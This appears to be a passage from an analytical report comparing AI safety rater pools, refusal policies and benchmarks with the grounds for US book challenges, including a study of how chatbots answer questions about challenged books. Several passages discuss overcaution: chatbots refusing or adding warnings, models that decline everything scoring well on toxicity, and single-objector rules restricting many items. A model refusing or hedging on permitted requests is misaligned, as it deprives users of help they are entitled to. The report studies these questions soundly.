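The rater pools that researchers have described are more liberal than the groups that send lists of books to Texas schools. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues sought a politically mixed group when they recruited 641 Americans through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, but 59 percent were liberal and 29 percent conservative. The raters for another large dataset of toxicity judgements were 41 percent liberal, 27 percent conservative and 26 percent independent, according to *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026). Sap and colleagues add that some makers of hate-speech datasets chose liberal workers on purpose.

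Commercial pools of raters may look different, but AI companies have published little about who rates their current chatbots. Outsiders generally don't know the raters' politics, religion or nationality, how many people judge each answer, or how much of the rating AI models now do. *LaMDA* (2022), an older Google paper, describes the crowdworkers who judged an early chatbot for safety, who skewed towards ages 25 to 34.

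Even researchers inside a company may lack demographic data on raters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, compared members of the public with raters trained in safety policy. They had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether the two groups differed because of training or background.

### What raters disagree about

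Most safety datasets have used three to five raters per item, too few to show how opinions are distributed. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. About 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

Rastogi and colleagues applied a similar design to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and showed them 1,000 images with their prompts. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers had favoured images on which trained raters disagreed, so agreement on ordinary images would probably have been higher.

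To see which images divided people, the researchers repeatedly drew one panel of five raters from a single group and another from everyone else. Of the 450 images that concerned bias or hatred, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 as harmful that the other panels usually passed. Sexual images were less contentious by one measure. The trained raters and two automated classifiers all found the same 88 of the 1,000 images unsafe, and 51 of those were sexual, although only 300 of the full set were.

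Religion and sexuality divide people across countries too. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English-language social media comments. Each person rated about 40 comments from a set of 4,554, and every comment had at least three raters from each of eight regions. The regions' majority votes differed most on comments that mentioned a religious group, gay people or transgender people, with an average standard deviation of 0.47. The figure was 0.41 for comments the team had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them, and 0.31 for comments that expressed moral sentiments.

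One comment suggested that growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage doesn't change God's law. Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and Oceania did not. The scores don't include the raters' reasons, so a rater in Cairo who disliked the mention of same-sex marriage and a rater in Toronto who disliked the condemnation of it could have given the same score.

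In the United States, *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how people rated posts about their own group with how outsiders rated them. Disagreement was highest for posts about Black people and LGBTQ+ people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) let participants choose their own subjects. Participants asked to raise something controversial in their community chose abortion, LGBTQ+ identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians especially often.

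Race, religion and LGBTQ+ identity therefore divide raters and also draw book challenges. Sexual content is the most common ground for challenges, but it doesn't stand out in these studies as a source of disagreement. However, none of the studies tested anything much like a sex scene in a serious novel, which might well divide people.

Raters agree far more about hazard content. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained raters judged 3,000 answers to plainly dangerous requests, on subjects such as child abuse, illegal items and fraud. All three agreed on 92 percent of the answers, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.83. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 0.24 for images, because these raters applied detailed guidelines to clear-cut cases instead of giving their own opinions. But agreement was high, as the common-cause explanation would predict, which suggests that refusals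 to help with fraud depend little on the tastes of a particular rater pool.

### Swearing, racism and purity

Sap and colleagues' study is the most comparable to the book disputes because they measured their raters' beliefs. All 641 raters judged the same 15 posts. Five contained harmless swearing, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, five expressed prejudice against Black people, and five were in African American English.

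Conservatives found the swearing more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17), and the correlation between traditional values and finding it offensive was higher, at 0.25. Conservatives were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist, a much stronger correlation of −0.44. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that goes with it, so traditional values account for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings of swearing, and politics for about 19 percent of the variation in ratings of racism.

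A chatbot trained only on traditionalists' ratings would probably be more prudish about swearing and more tolerant of racial prejudice than one trained only on liberals' ratings. In Greene and Shapiro's test, the models that rewrote attacks on LGBT people behaved more like the chatbot trained on liberals' ratings.

The political link was less robust than those figures suggest. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, Sap and colleagues found no significant relation between raters' politics and their ratings of anti-Black posts. Raters who endorsed racist beliefs still rated the posts as less racist, but the effect was modest.

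The D3CODE participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral concerns, and *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analysed their answers. One concern was Purity, the wish to avoid contamination or degradation of the body and spirit. It resembles the belief, common among the book challengers Knox interviewed, that reading can corrupt a child's character. Another was Care, the wish to spare others physical or emotional harm.

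Concerns about Care and Purity both helped explain why regions differed, but Purity mattered less. With all three measured on five-point scales, a person who scored one point above the national average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for the same difference in Purity.

A more recent study of requests to AI systems also found slight signs of the challengers' outlook. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Raters who valued power and authority over universal benevolence gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children, but these effects were tiny. The importance of religion to a rater had no significant effect of its own.

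### Are raters just careless?

Some of this disagreement is surely error. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing through the task or giving every conversation the same label, and they acknowledge that error and sincere belief are hard to separate. Separating them is even harder with only three raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines a well-known hate-speech dataset, acknowledges that a two-to-one split might only mean that someone misread the post.

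The differences between demographic groups are also small. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, a woman had a 55 percent chance of giving an image a higher harm score than a man did, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The chance was 57 percent for Black raters compared with white raters, and 50.3 percent for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. Li and colleagues found that the content of the request explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained only 2 percent, or 7 percent when they allowed the traits to interact.

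But carelessness can't explain why raters with more traditional values give swearing higher ratings, or why those with more racist beliefs give racist posts lower ones, since random mistakes would weaken such patterns. In the D3CODE data, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. The individual share reflects how each person tended to rate dozens of comments, so momentary inattention can't be its main cause.

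Disagreement among raters may partly reflect how they use the rating scale, because some give high scores to everything. That habit matters less in preference data, since someone who scores both answers a point too high still prefers the same one. Rating studies therefore probably overstate how much raters would disagree when comparing two answers.

Clearer instructions don't remove the disagreement either. Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of extremely offensive language. Participants who had the definition still differed significantly by region, though somewhat less than those who didn't.

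The evidence suggests that raters disagree for real reasons, and that these have more to do with personal outlook than with demographics. A company that balanced its pool of raters by gender and ethnicity could still miss most of the variation. Narrower demographic groups capture a little more of it. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, young Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while for young raters as a whole the ratio was barely above one.

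### Objecting on other people's behalf

Book challengers worry that a novel will harm children, often other people's, and rarely complain of harm to themselves. Raters showed a similar pattern in a study by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and the scores for others were higher on average. In much of the analysis, the researchers took the higher score as the rater's view, so a guess about someone else's reaction could replace the rater's own.

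Such guesses can be wrong. In *ModelCitizens*, outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, possibly because Americans have become especially alert to prejudice against these groups. A chatbot trained on outsiders' ratings might refuse things that the people it was supposed to protect would not mind.

Most book challenges are made in the name of parents. DICES, PRISM and Rastogi and colleagues' study did not record whether raters had children, so they can't show whether parents judge differently from everyone else.

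PRISM put its raters in the position of a library's readers. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who wrote their own requests and scored the replies of 21 models from 1 to 100. Refusals lowered the scores more than disclaimers about an AI having no personal opinions did. Refusals, disclaimers and formatting together explained only 6 percent of the variation, and the models date from 2023, but the direction of the effect makes sense because a refusal deprived these people of something they had asked for. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were trying to provoke bad behaviour and had no use for the answer, so they lost nothing when the model declined. The same person might plausibly rate refusals well in Anthropic's task and badly in PRISM's.

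### One objector or a majority

How an organisation combines people's judgements can matter more than what those people think. Suppose five raters examine an item, and each has a 5 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so at least one person objects to 23 percent of items. A majority requires three or more objections, which has a probability of

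10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five raters object, and 5 ways to choose which four object. A majority objects to about 0.1 percent of items. With the same raters and opinions, a rule that lets one person block an item restricts almost 200 times as many items as majority rule does.

| Chance that each rater objects | At least one of five objects | At least three of five object |
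|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

Some items draw more objections than others. If a quarter of the items each had a 20 percent chance of offending any given rater and the rest offended nobody, the average chance of offense would still be 5 percent. At least one of five raters would then object to 17 percent of items, and a majority would object to 1.4 percent. Shared sensitivities narrow the gap between the single-complaint and majority rules, but it remains wide.

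A school district also has far more than five potential objectors. If 10,000 adults could complain, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of objecting to a particular book, the chance of at least one complaint would be about 63 percent. One person in 10,000 can therefore force a review, while an opinion that rare would have almost no effect in a rater pool.

When raters disagree, AI developers mostly follow the majority. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) calls majority voting the standard practice for combining safety labels. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium, describes a typical case where three trained raters voted on each response. They cleared 302 of 660 responses that an automated classifier had flagged as unsafe. Preference training goes further and magnifies whichever view is more common.

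Some labelling schemes give objectors more power. For Google's LaMDA, a response counted as safe only if at least two of three crowdworkers cleared it on every safety objective. The objectives covered content ranging from instructions for violent assault to gratuitous profanity and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. One crowdworker couldn't have a response marked unsafe, but two could, and the long list of objectives gave them many grounds for doing so.

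A long list of questions has a similar effect on a single rater's verdict. In DICES, a rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions. A rater with an independent 1 percent chance of answering yes to each question would call about 15 percent of conversations unsafe.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* makes the proposal closest to a single-objector rule in these studies. The paper inferred the rules that different demographic groups seemed to follow, and found that most groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. It suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a model flags anything that any group considers harmful. This would protect people whom majority voting ignores, but the restrictions would add up. If ten groups each objected to a different 5 percent of items,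 the combined policy would flag half of all items. A group would still need a consistent pattern of objections to add a rule, whereas one person can challenge a book.

Other researchers record raters' disagreement in their labels. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) used three raters and several grades of caution, ranging from "possibly" needing caution to definitely needing it. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used three AI judges, which often disagreed. It reserves its "safe core" and "unsafe core" labels for unanimous verdicts and puts disputed cases in between. A chatbot could use such labels to answer disputed requests with more care, though someone still has to decide which of them it should refuse.

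AI judges may also be poor substitutes for a varied group of people. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would, its scores correlated only weakly with that group's (about 0.23). Larger models might do better.

Companies can also overrule the majority by relying on their own specialists. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with a label that one in-house expert had assigned and five others had checked. The two differed on 34 percent of the conversations, and in nearly all of those the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". The researchers had balanced the sample between safe and unsafe labels, so the gap in ordinary conversations could be quite different. Specialists are not always stricter than the public. Google's trained raters passed many of the images of bias that the public panel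 considered harmful, partly because the selection favoured images that most of the trained raters had passed.

A single complaint can still change a chatbot if it goes to the company instead of into the ratings. OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected, without needing a majority of raters to agree. Complaining directly to the company resembles a book challenge much more than preference training does.

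### Training models on different groups' ratings

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to estimate what would happen if different people chose the chatbot for everyone. When only men or only white people chose, people outside that group tended to end up with a model they liked less. No choice pleased most people, and in the US sample even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite among the four or so they saw.

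In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' judgements. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity, but conservatives rated the replies as more emotionally aware.

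The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The raters' norms therefore influenced the models, but the effects were small.

The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Compared with no training, keeping every rating cut the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and majority voting by 0.158. The gap between the first and last methods was more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many training examples, but averaging produced only one example per reply and did nearly as well, so the extra data can't fully explain the result. Using only replies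 on which all the raters agreed cut toxicity by just 0.039, probably because raters had disagreed about 85 percent of the replies, which left little to train on.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, but their experiment supports this only for toxicity, which another AI model scored. They did not measure over-refusal, so a model that politely declined every request would have scored extremely well on toxicity.

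## Written refusal categories compared with the grounds for book challenges

Before a company's raters begin work, someone has usually listed the kinds of request to worry about. Several of these lists are public, so anyone can compare them with the reasons people give for removing books.

The lists used here serve different purposes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are rules for customers. They set out what people may not use a chatbot for, and only indirectly what the chatbot should decline. AILuminate is a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the test's 12 categories of hazardous answer, which MLCommons still uses.

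*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests how often models refuse, using 440 requests in 44 categories. The researchers built the list of categories by merging those of ten earlier datasets. GPT-4 sorted the old test requests into the merged categories, and four of the researchers read whatever didn't fit and revised the list until they agreed no more changes were needed. The paper calls the topics "potentially unsafe" and leaves developers to decide which ones matter.

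### The comparison

In the table, "forbids" means that a list rules out all explicit treatment of a theme, "limits" means that it rules out only some treatments, and "limits attacks" means that it restricts only hostility towards a group. For SORRY-Bench, these terms mean that the benchmark tests whether a model refuses such content.

| Challenge ground | OpenAI | Anthropic | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
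|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Limits: minors, consent, real people | Forbids | Limits: pornography, erotic chat; permits clinical description | Forbids |
| LGBTQ themes | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks |
| Race and racism | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks; permits teaching about hatred | Limits attacks |
| Politics and activism | Limits: campaigning, lobbying | Limits: deception | Limits: voting advice without a disclaimer | Limits: promoting beliefs |
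| Religion | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks and missionary work |
| Profanity | No mention | No mention | No mention | Limits: lewd words |
| Drugs | Limits: illegal goods, promotion to minors | Limits: illegal production and sale | Limits: encouraging drug crime; permits description | Limits: making drugs, promoting their use |
| Violence | Limits: real violence, graphic content for minors | Limits: glorifying or trivialising it | Limits: encouraging it; permits description | Limits: help with crimes, gore |

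"Limits" appears in 27 of the 32 cells and covers very different rules. On violence and drugs, the lists mostly restrict encouragement or practical help. Under AILuminate's rules, an answer may describe a murder but not endorse one, and a bank robber in a story may urge an accomplice to go through with the robbery. Anthropic's ban on glorifying graphic violence depends more on tone, so it is closer to a complaint about a book. SORRY-Bench goes further, with a category for explicit content that isn't sexual. Its example is a scene in which a boy in children's clothes turns into a bloody giant monster. The 1954 comics code banned werewolves and would probably have barred this scene.

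OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on politics have little in common with a complaint that a library book promotes the wrong views. OpenAI bans campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic also used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, but its current policy focuses on deception, such as fake accounts and false information about voting. SORRY-Bench is closer to the book challenges because it has categories for promoting political, ethical and religious beliefs. Its example for religion is a request for a tweet in favour of Christianity. Elsewhere it includes a request for a comic strip that makes fun of Christians, and the film industry's Production Code barred similar ridicule of a faith in films.

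None of the lists has a rule against ordinary swearing. SORRY-Bench has a category called "lewd and obscene words", but its example is a request to talk dirty. The category belongs to a group that also includes insulting, threatening and libelous words. In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Supreme Court used similar wording for speech that governments may punish: "the lewd and obscene, the profane, the libelous, and the insulting". The similarity suggests that Xie and colleagues may have borrowed the wording from First Amendment law rather than from library complaints, leaving out "the profane".

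### Sexual content

OpenAI's rules on sexual content depend mainly on age, consent and whether the person is real. They prohibit sexualising anyone under 18, sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and misleading use of a real person's likeness. They don't mention sex scenes between adult characters, but OpenAI's other rules may still prevent ChatGPT from writing them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company's 2024 Model Spec included a rule against responding with "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. Yuan and colleagues describe a separate specification for erotic content.

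Anthropic's policy is closer to the challengers' position. It forbids depicting sex acts, writing about sexual fantasies and engaging in erotic chats, and it states no exception for literature. Applied literally to the banned titles that PEN America reviewed, it would rule out at least the tenth that describe consensual sex on the page but allow most of the others.

The policy gives no specific reason for this ban. Protecting children and real people can't explain it, because the ban also covers invented adults. The text is compatible with two other explanations. Anthropic may be worried about embarrassing headlines or about business customers who don't want erotica, which would be convergence, or the drafters may share an old sense of what is decent, which would be inheritance.

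AILuminate treats sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, one that matters in some products but not others, so testers can leave it out. Ghosh and colleagues give children's products as an example of where it would matter. AILuminate allows answers that encourage consensual sex, unless they are pornographic or part of an erotic chat. This is more like a library shelving adult and children's books separately than a demand to remove books.

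OpenAI's rules for teenagers are the closest match to a school book challenge. They prohibit exposing minors to "age-inappropriate content", including graphic sexual or violent material. School libraries also serve minors, so these rules are a fairer comparison than rules for adults. Both OpenAI and the challengers object to material as unsuitable for children. The policy doesn't define "age-inappropriate", and someone who calls *And Tango Makes Three* sexually explicit would presumably call it age-inappropriate too.

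The lists are strictest when the characters are minors. AILuminate generally lets an answer describe a crime, but an answer that describes the sexual abuse of someone under 18 fails. *Sold*, a novel about a girl trafficked into a brothel, contains such abuse, so a rule that most people would support could apply to one of the books most often removed from schools. AILuminate's exception for stories might cover the novel, but the guidance's only example of that exception is the bank robbery. Anthropic prohibits sexualising minors even in fiction, though a novel that condemns the abuse arguably doesn't do that.

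### Race and LGBTQ themes

The AI rules and the book challenges often take opposite approaches to race. Under AILuminate's rules, an answer fails if it demeans people for "sensitive personal characteristics", but not if it demeans them for their job, politics or criminal record. Anthropic prohibits promoting discrimination and lists race, religion, sexual orientation and caste among the protected attributes. OpenAI's policy names no groups but bans harassment and "hate-based violence".

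Many of the challenged books are about racism, a subject that a chatbot could discuss under any of these rules. AILuminate's exception for education allows an answer to explain historically hateful views if it treats the victims with respect, which would ordinarily cover a history of lynching.

The complaints that best match these rules come from progressives who accuse a book of racism, though few of those complaints appear in library records. A conservative parent could also say that a book about racism demeans white children. That stated ground would match AILuminate's hate category, but a rater who read the book might well disagree with the parent.

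No list has a category for LGBTQ themes, a frequent ground for book challenges. The lists treat gay and transgender people as people to protect. Anthropic, for instance, forbids using its models to infer someone's sexual orientation from biometric data. The film and comics codes, by contrast, banned "sex perversion".

AILuminate may have left LGBTQ themes off its hazard list partly because its working group, mostly researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus and wanted a minimum standard for every region. A theme that some governments restrict and others protect would be hard to include in such a standard. Ghosh and colleagues expect some companies to be stricter than the benchmark, so companies that use it may still restrict LGBTQ themes.

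The written rules are evidence against the inheritance claim on this point, but they are not conclusive. A rater who believes they are following a neutral rule could still judge a story about two fathers to be "age-inappropriate", and a model could classify it the same way.

### Refusal categories without a counterpart

One can also start from the refusal categories and look for matching challenge grounds. The result depends on what counts as a match. A match by theme requires only a shared subject, so a category for violent crime matches complaints about violent novels. A match by ground is stricter: the category must rule out material because of what it depicts or says, as people who challenge books do.

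| List | Categories | No match by theme | No match by ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 27 | 33 |

When the categories are matched by ground, about three-quarters of each list has no counterpart. The unmatched categories include weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and privacy, which mostly concern hazard content, as well as copyright and unqualified medical or legal advice. Librarians are rarely asked to remove a novel because it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. One of Anthropic's prohibitions is the reverse of a book challenge, since it bars customers from using its models to identify content for a government organisation to censor.

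Some of these decisions are debatable. The table counts self-harm in AILuminate and SORRY-Bench as unmatched, but people have challenged Jay Asher's novel *Thirteen Reasons Why* over its treatment of suicide. Counting that as a match would lower each figure for those two lists by one. Even so, both lists mainly cover encouraging or helping someone to self-harm, and AILuminate expressly allows descriptions of it.

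### How categories create and hide matches

The shares also depend on how finely a list divides its subject. Xie and colleagues deliberately split broad categories such as "illegal activities", and 19 of their 44 categories concern crimes or civil wrongs. Combining those 19 into one would leave 26 categories and lower the share with no match by ground from 75 to 58 percent, without changing the rules. OpenAI's policy has five main headings, and only two of them, privacy and the training of other models, contain nothing that matches a challenge ground by theme. Weapons and hacking appear under the same heading as sexual violence, so a count of headings would miss them.

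A broad category can also create a misleading match. von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals in public training data into 16 categories, one of which, "NSFW", combines explicit, racist and violent content. A researcher who compared that category with library records of book challenges would find three matches, even if the racist content was abuse and the challenged book was a history of segregation.

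They also concluded that no complete set of categories can avoid overlap. Asking a text-only model for a graphic picture, for example, is both unsuitable and impossible to fulfil. El Touny used their scheme to interpret Copilot's refusal to summarise material on the war in Gaza and put it in three categories: a block imposed by the developer, dangerous information and NSFW content. Adding up the totals for each category would therefore count that refusal three times.

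Leaving a theme off a study's list makes AI companies seem less concerned with it. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested models on weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. These topics suited a study of whether models can predict their own refusals, but they don't include sexual content, the most common ground for challenging books. Someone who treated them as a full list of what chatbots refuse would wrongly conclude that AI companies had no interest in sexual content.

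A model may refuse a request involving a challenged book for reasons unrelated to the challenge. SORRY-Bench includes a request for a long passage from the first Harry Potter novel. The series was often challenged for promoting witchcraft, but the request is included on copyright grounds. A researcher who recorded only the book and the refusal would wrongly count this as a match between refusals and book challenges.

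Joad and colleagues provide a larger example of how requests on the same subject can be refused for different reasons. For their study of 11 kinds of refusal, they had a language model label each request's subject without giving it the kind of refusal, then merged the labels into 18 subjects. Politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds, and technology and health each appeared in 10. The largest subject, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12 percent of the requests.

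Joad and colleagues chose requests from tests of refusal, so their figures don't measure what share of ordinary political questions a chatbot declines, and the study doesn't show that chatbots avoid politics. Some of the groups have nothing to do with safety. For example, a question about who will win a future election could belong to one of them because nobody knows the answer.

The label also combines politics with law, so it could cover a request to draft a lease. Four of the 11 groups came from SORRY-Bench, which has categories for political campaigning and legal advice, so part of the result follows from those categories. The study does support its narrower conclusion that the subject of a request doesn't determine the kind of refusal.

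### Testing the table with two coders

Two people could make the comparison independently to check how far it depends on one person's judgement. The procedure Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would suit this task. They revised their written coding rules over three pilot rounds of 20 to 25 answers each. Two of them then separately coded 100 chatbot answers, and they measured their agreement before settling any disputes.

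They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each mark. The two researchers scored a perfect 1 on whether and why a chatbot declined, and averaged 0.953 on finer features of the wording. They had helped write the coding rules, so outsiders would probably agree less.

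Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when one label is very common. Li and colleagues also compared an AI judge's labels with the agreed human labels, and the two matched 96 percent of the time on whether a refusal began with an explanation, but kappa was only 0.55.

The comparison of challenge grounds with AI rules has the same problem, because 27 of its 32 cells are marked "limits", three "no mention" and two "forbids". Two coders who used the marks in those proportions would agree by chance on about 72 percent of cells. If they actually agreed on 28 cells, or 88 percent, kappa would be (0.875 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725), or about 0.55.

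With only 32 cells, one or two changed answers would also change kappa substantially. The coders could get more data by deciding separately whether each of the 71 categories in the second table has a match. They should work from the full definitions, since someone who read only the category titles would mark LGBTQ themes as "no mention" throughout. It would also help to choose coders with different politics and not tell them which result would support the inheritance claim.

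A better test would replace the themes with passages that people have objected to. For each passage, the coders would decide whether a given list would prohibit a chatbot from writing something similar, and under which rule. Two coders should easily agree that no list rules out the penguins in *And Tango Makes Three*, and that Anthropic's policy rules out an explicit scene in a fantasy romance. They would find it harder to agree on *Sold*, because the answer depends on how far AILuminate's exception for stories extends.

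## How models respond to challenged books and their themes

Developers' written rules would let a chatbot discuss nearly every challenged book, but a trained model doesn't always follow them. In February 2026 Xucheng Yu, Emily Knox and Haohan Wang tested this on a large scale. Knox is the information scientist who had earlier interviewed book challengers.

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* used 200 challenged books and 200 unchallenged ones. The challenged books came from the American Library Association's lists for 2000 to 2023 and included *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Beloved* and *And Tango Makes Three*. The unchallenged books were classics and bestsellers, such as *Jane Eyre* and *Life of Pi*. The researchers asked six models 17 questions about each book and collected 40,800 answers. Some questions were plain requests for a summary or a recommendation,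 while others were written as if by a parent, a teacher or a 13-year-old.

The models refused only 30 times, or in 0.07 percent of their answers. Of these refusals, 27 were for challenged books and 3 were for unchallenged ones. The models differed in how often they used cautionary phrases, which the researchers counted as warnings.

| Model | Refusals, challenged books | Warnings, challenged books | Warnings, unchallenged books | Gap in points |
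|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 37.7% | 29.3% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 46.3% | 36.3% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 47.9% | 32.6% | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 41.5% | 30.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7 | 42.0% | 32.6% | 9.4 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0 | 51.9% | 39.1% | 12.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 44.6% | 33.3% | 11.2 |

Grok never refused to discuss a challenged book, but it gave the most warnings. It warned about unchallenged books slightly more often than Claude warned about challenged ones.

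These results rule out the crudest version of the inheritance claim, in which a model treats a challenged book as a forbidden subject. They are a weaker test of subtler versions, because people who challenge books want to keep them away from children but discuss the contents at length themselves. For example, a mother who wants *Sold* removed from a school library would probably be pleased if a chatbot warned other parents about it.

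### What counted as a warning

The researchers used software to search the answers for phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit". The question with the largest gap, 19 points, asked the model to explain for a library catalogue why the book "has been challenged or restricted in some places". A correct answer about a challenged book repeats the objectors' complaint, so the software would count "sexually explicit" as a warning even if the model was only reporting that complaint. Most of the unchallenged books had no complaint to report. This gap is therefore a better measure of whether the models know a book's history than of how cautious they are.

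Two other questions also suggested that the book was controversial. Without these three, the average gap for the remaining 14 questions is 9.0 points, almost the same as the 9.1 for all 17, so leading questions didn't create the overall difference. (The 9.1 should equal the 11.2 in the table, because the researchers asked every question equally often. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

The gap was much larger when questions involved teenagers or high-school classes. It averaged about 15 points across the five questions of this kind, compared with about 4 points across four plain questions that asked for a recommendation, a summary, the main themes or an opinion. One of the five came from a parent who wanted to know what content to be aware of, and a model could hardly answer that honestly about *Fifty Shades of Grey* without using a phrase that the software would count.

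The challenged and unchallenged books also differ in sexual content. Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by genre and period, but estimate that about 65 percent of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5 percent of the others. The models may have been responding to that content rather than to the history of challenges, as the common-cause explanation would predict if sexual content is unsuitable for some young readers. A better test would compare challenged books that contain no sex with unchallenged books that do. The sample included *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins raising a chick. A warning to parents about that book would be evidence of inheritance, but the paper gives no results for individual books.

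The unchallenged group included *The Kite Runner*, which the paper describes as the target of a few isolated challenges and absent from the library association's lists. But the association ranked it fourth among the most challenged books of 2017. One misplaced title in 200 would barely change the averages, though it suggests that the researchers did not check the group very thoroughly.

### Do models exaggerate the sex in challenged books?

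The models mentioned sexual content in 87.5 percent of answers about challenged books and 44.5 percent of answers about the others. Yu and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate the difference between the two groups, much as people exaggerate differences between social groups when they rely on stereotypes. They use a formula from research on stereotypes:

m = p + γ(p − q).

Here p is the true share of a group with some feature, q is the true share in the comparison group, and m is the share an observer reports. The observer is accurate if γ is zero and exaggerates the difference between the groups if γ is positive. With p = 0.65, q = 0.05 and m = 0.875, γ is 0.225/0.60, or about 0.38. The paper gives a γ of 0.22 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT-4o.

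But the researchers applied the formula only to the challenged books. An observer who exaggerates the difference should also understate how much sex the unchallenged books contain. For those books, the formula predicts 0.05 + 0.375 × (0.05 − 0.65), or −0.175. A share can't be negative, so the closest possible result is 0 percent, but the models mentioned sex in 44.5 percent of their answers about these books.

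| | Challenged books | Unchallenged books | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books estimated to contain sexual content | 65% | 5% | 60 |
| Answers that mention sexual content | 87.5% | 44.5% | 43 |

For both challenged and unchallenged books, the models mentioned sex more often than the books contain it, and the excess was larger for the unchallenged books. The answers therefore understated the difference between the two groups. The estimate that 5 percent of unchallenged books contain sexual content is shaky because it seems to rest on an audit of 40 books, of which two would have contained it. But even if the true share were 15 percent, the real gap would be 50 points, still larger than the gap in the answers.

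The software counts a mention of sexual content even when the answer says that a book has none, which is a natural thing to tell a worried parent. The labels therefore don't show that the models think *Jane Eyre* contains a lot of sexual content. The researchers checked a tenth of the labels by hand and agreed with 94 percent of them, but the labels only record whether the subject came up.

The models mentioned LGBTQ themes in 24.6 percent of answers about challenged books and 1.0 percent of answers about the others. Objectors had cited LGBTQ themes as the ground for challenging a quarter of the challenged books, so the models were probably describing the books fairly accurately. The models also mentioned race more often for challenged books, in 30.4 percent of answers compared with 14.0 percent.

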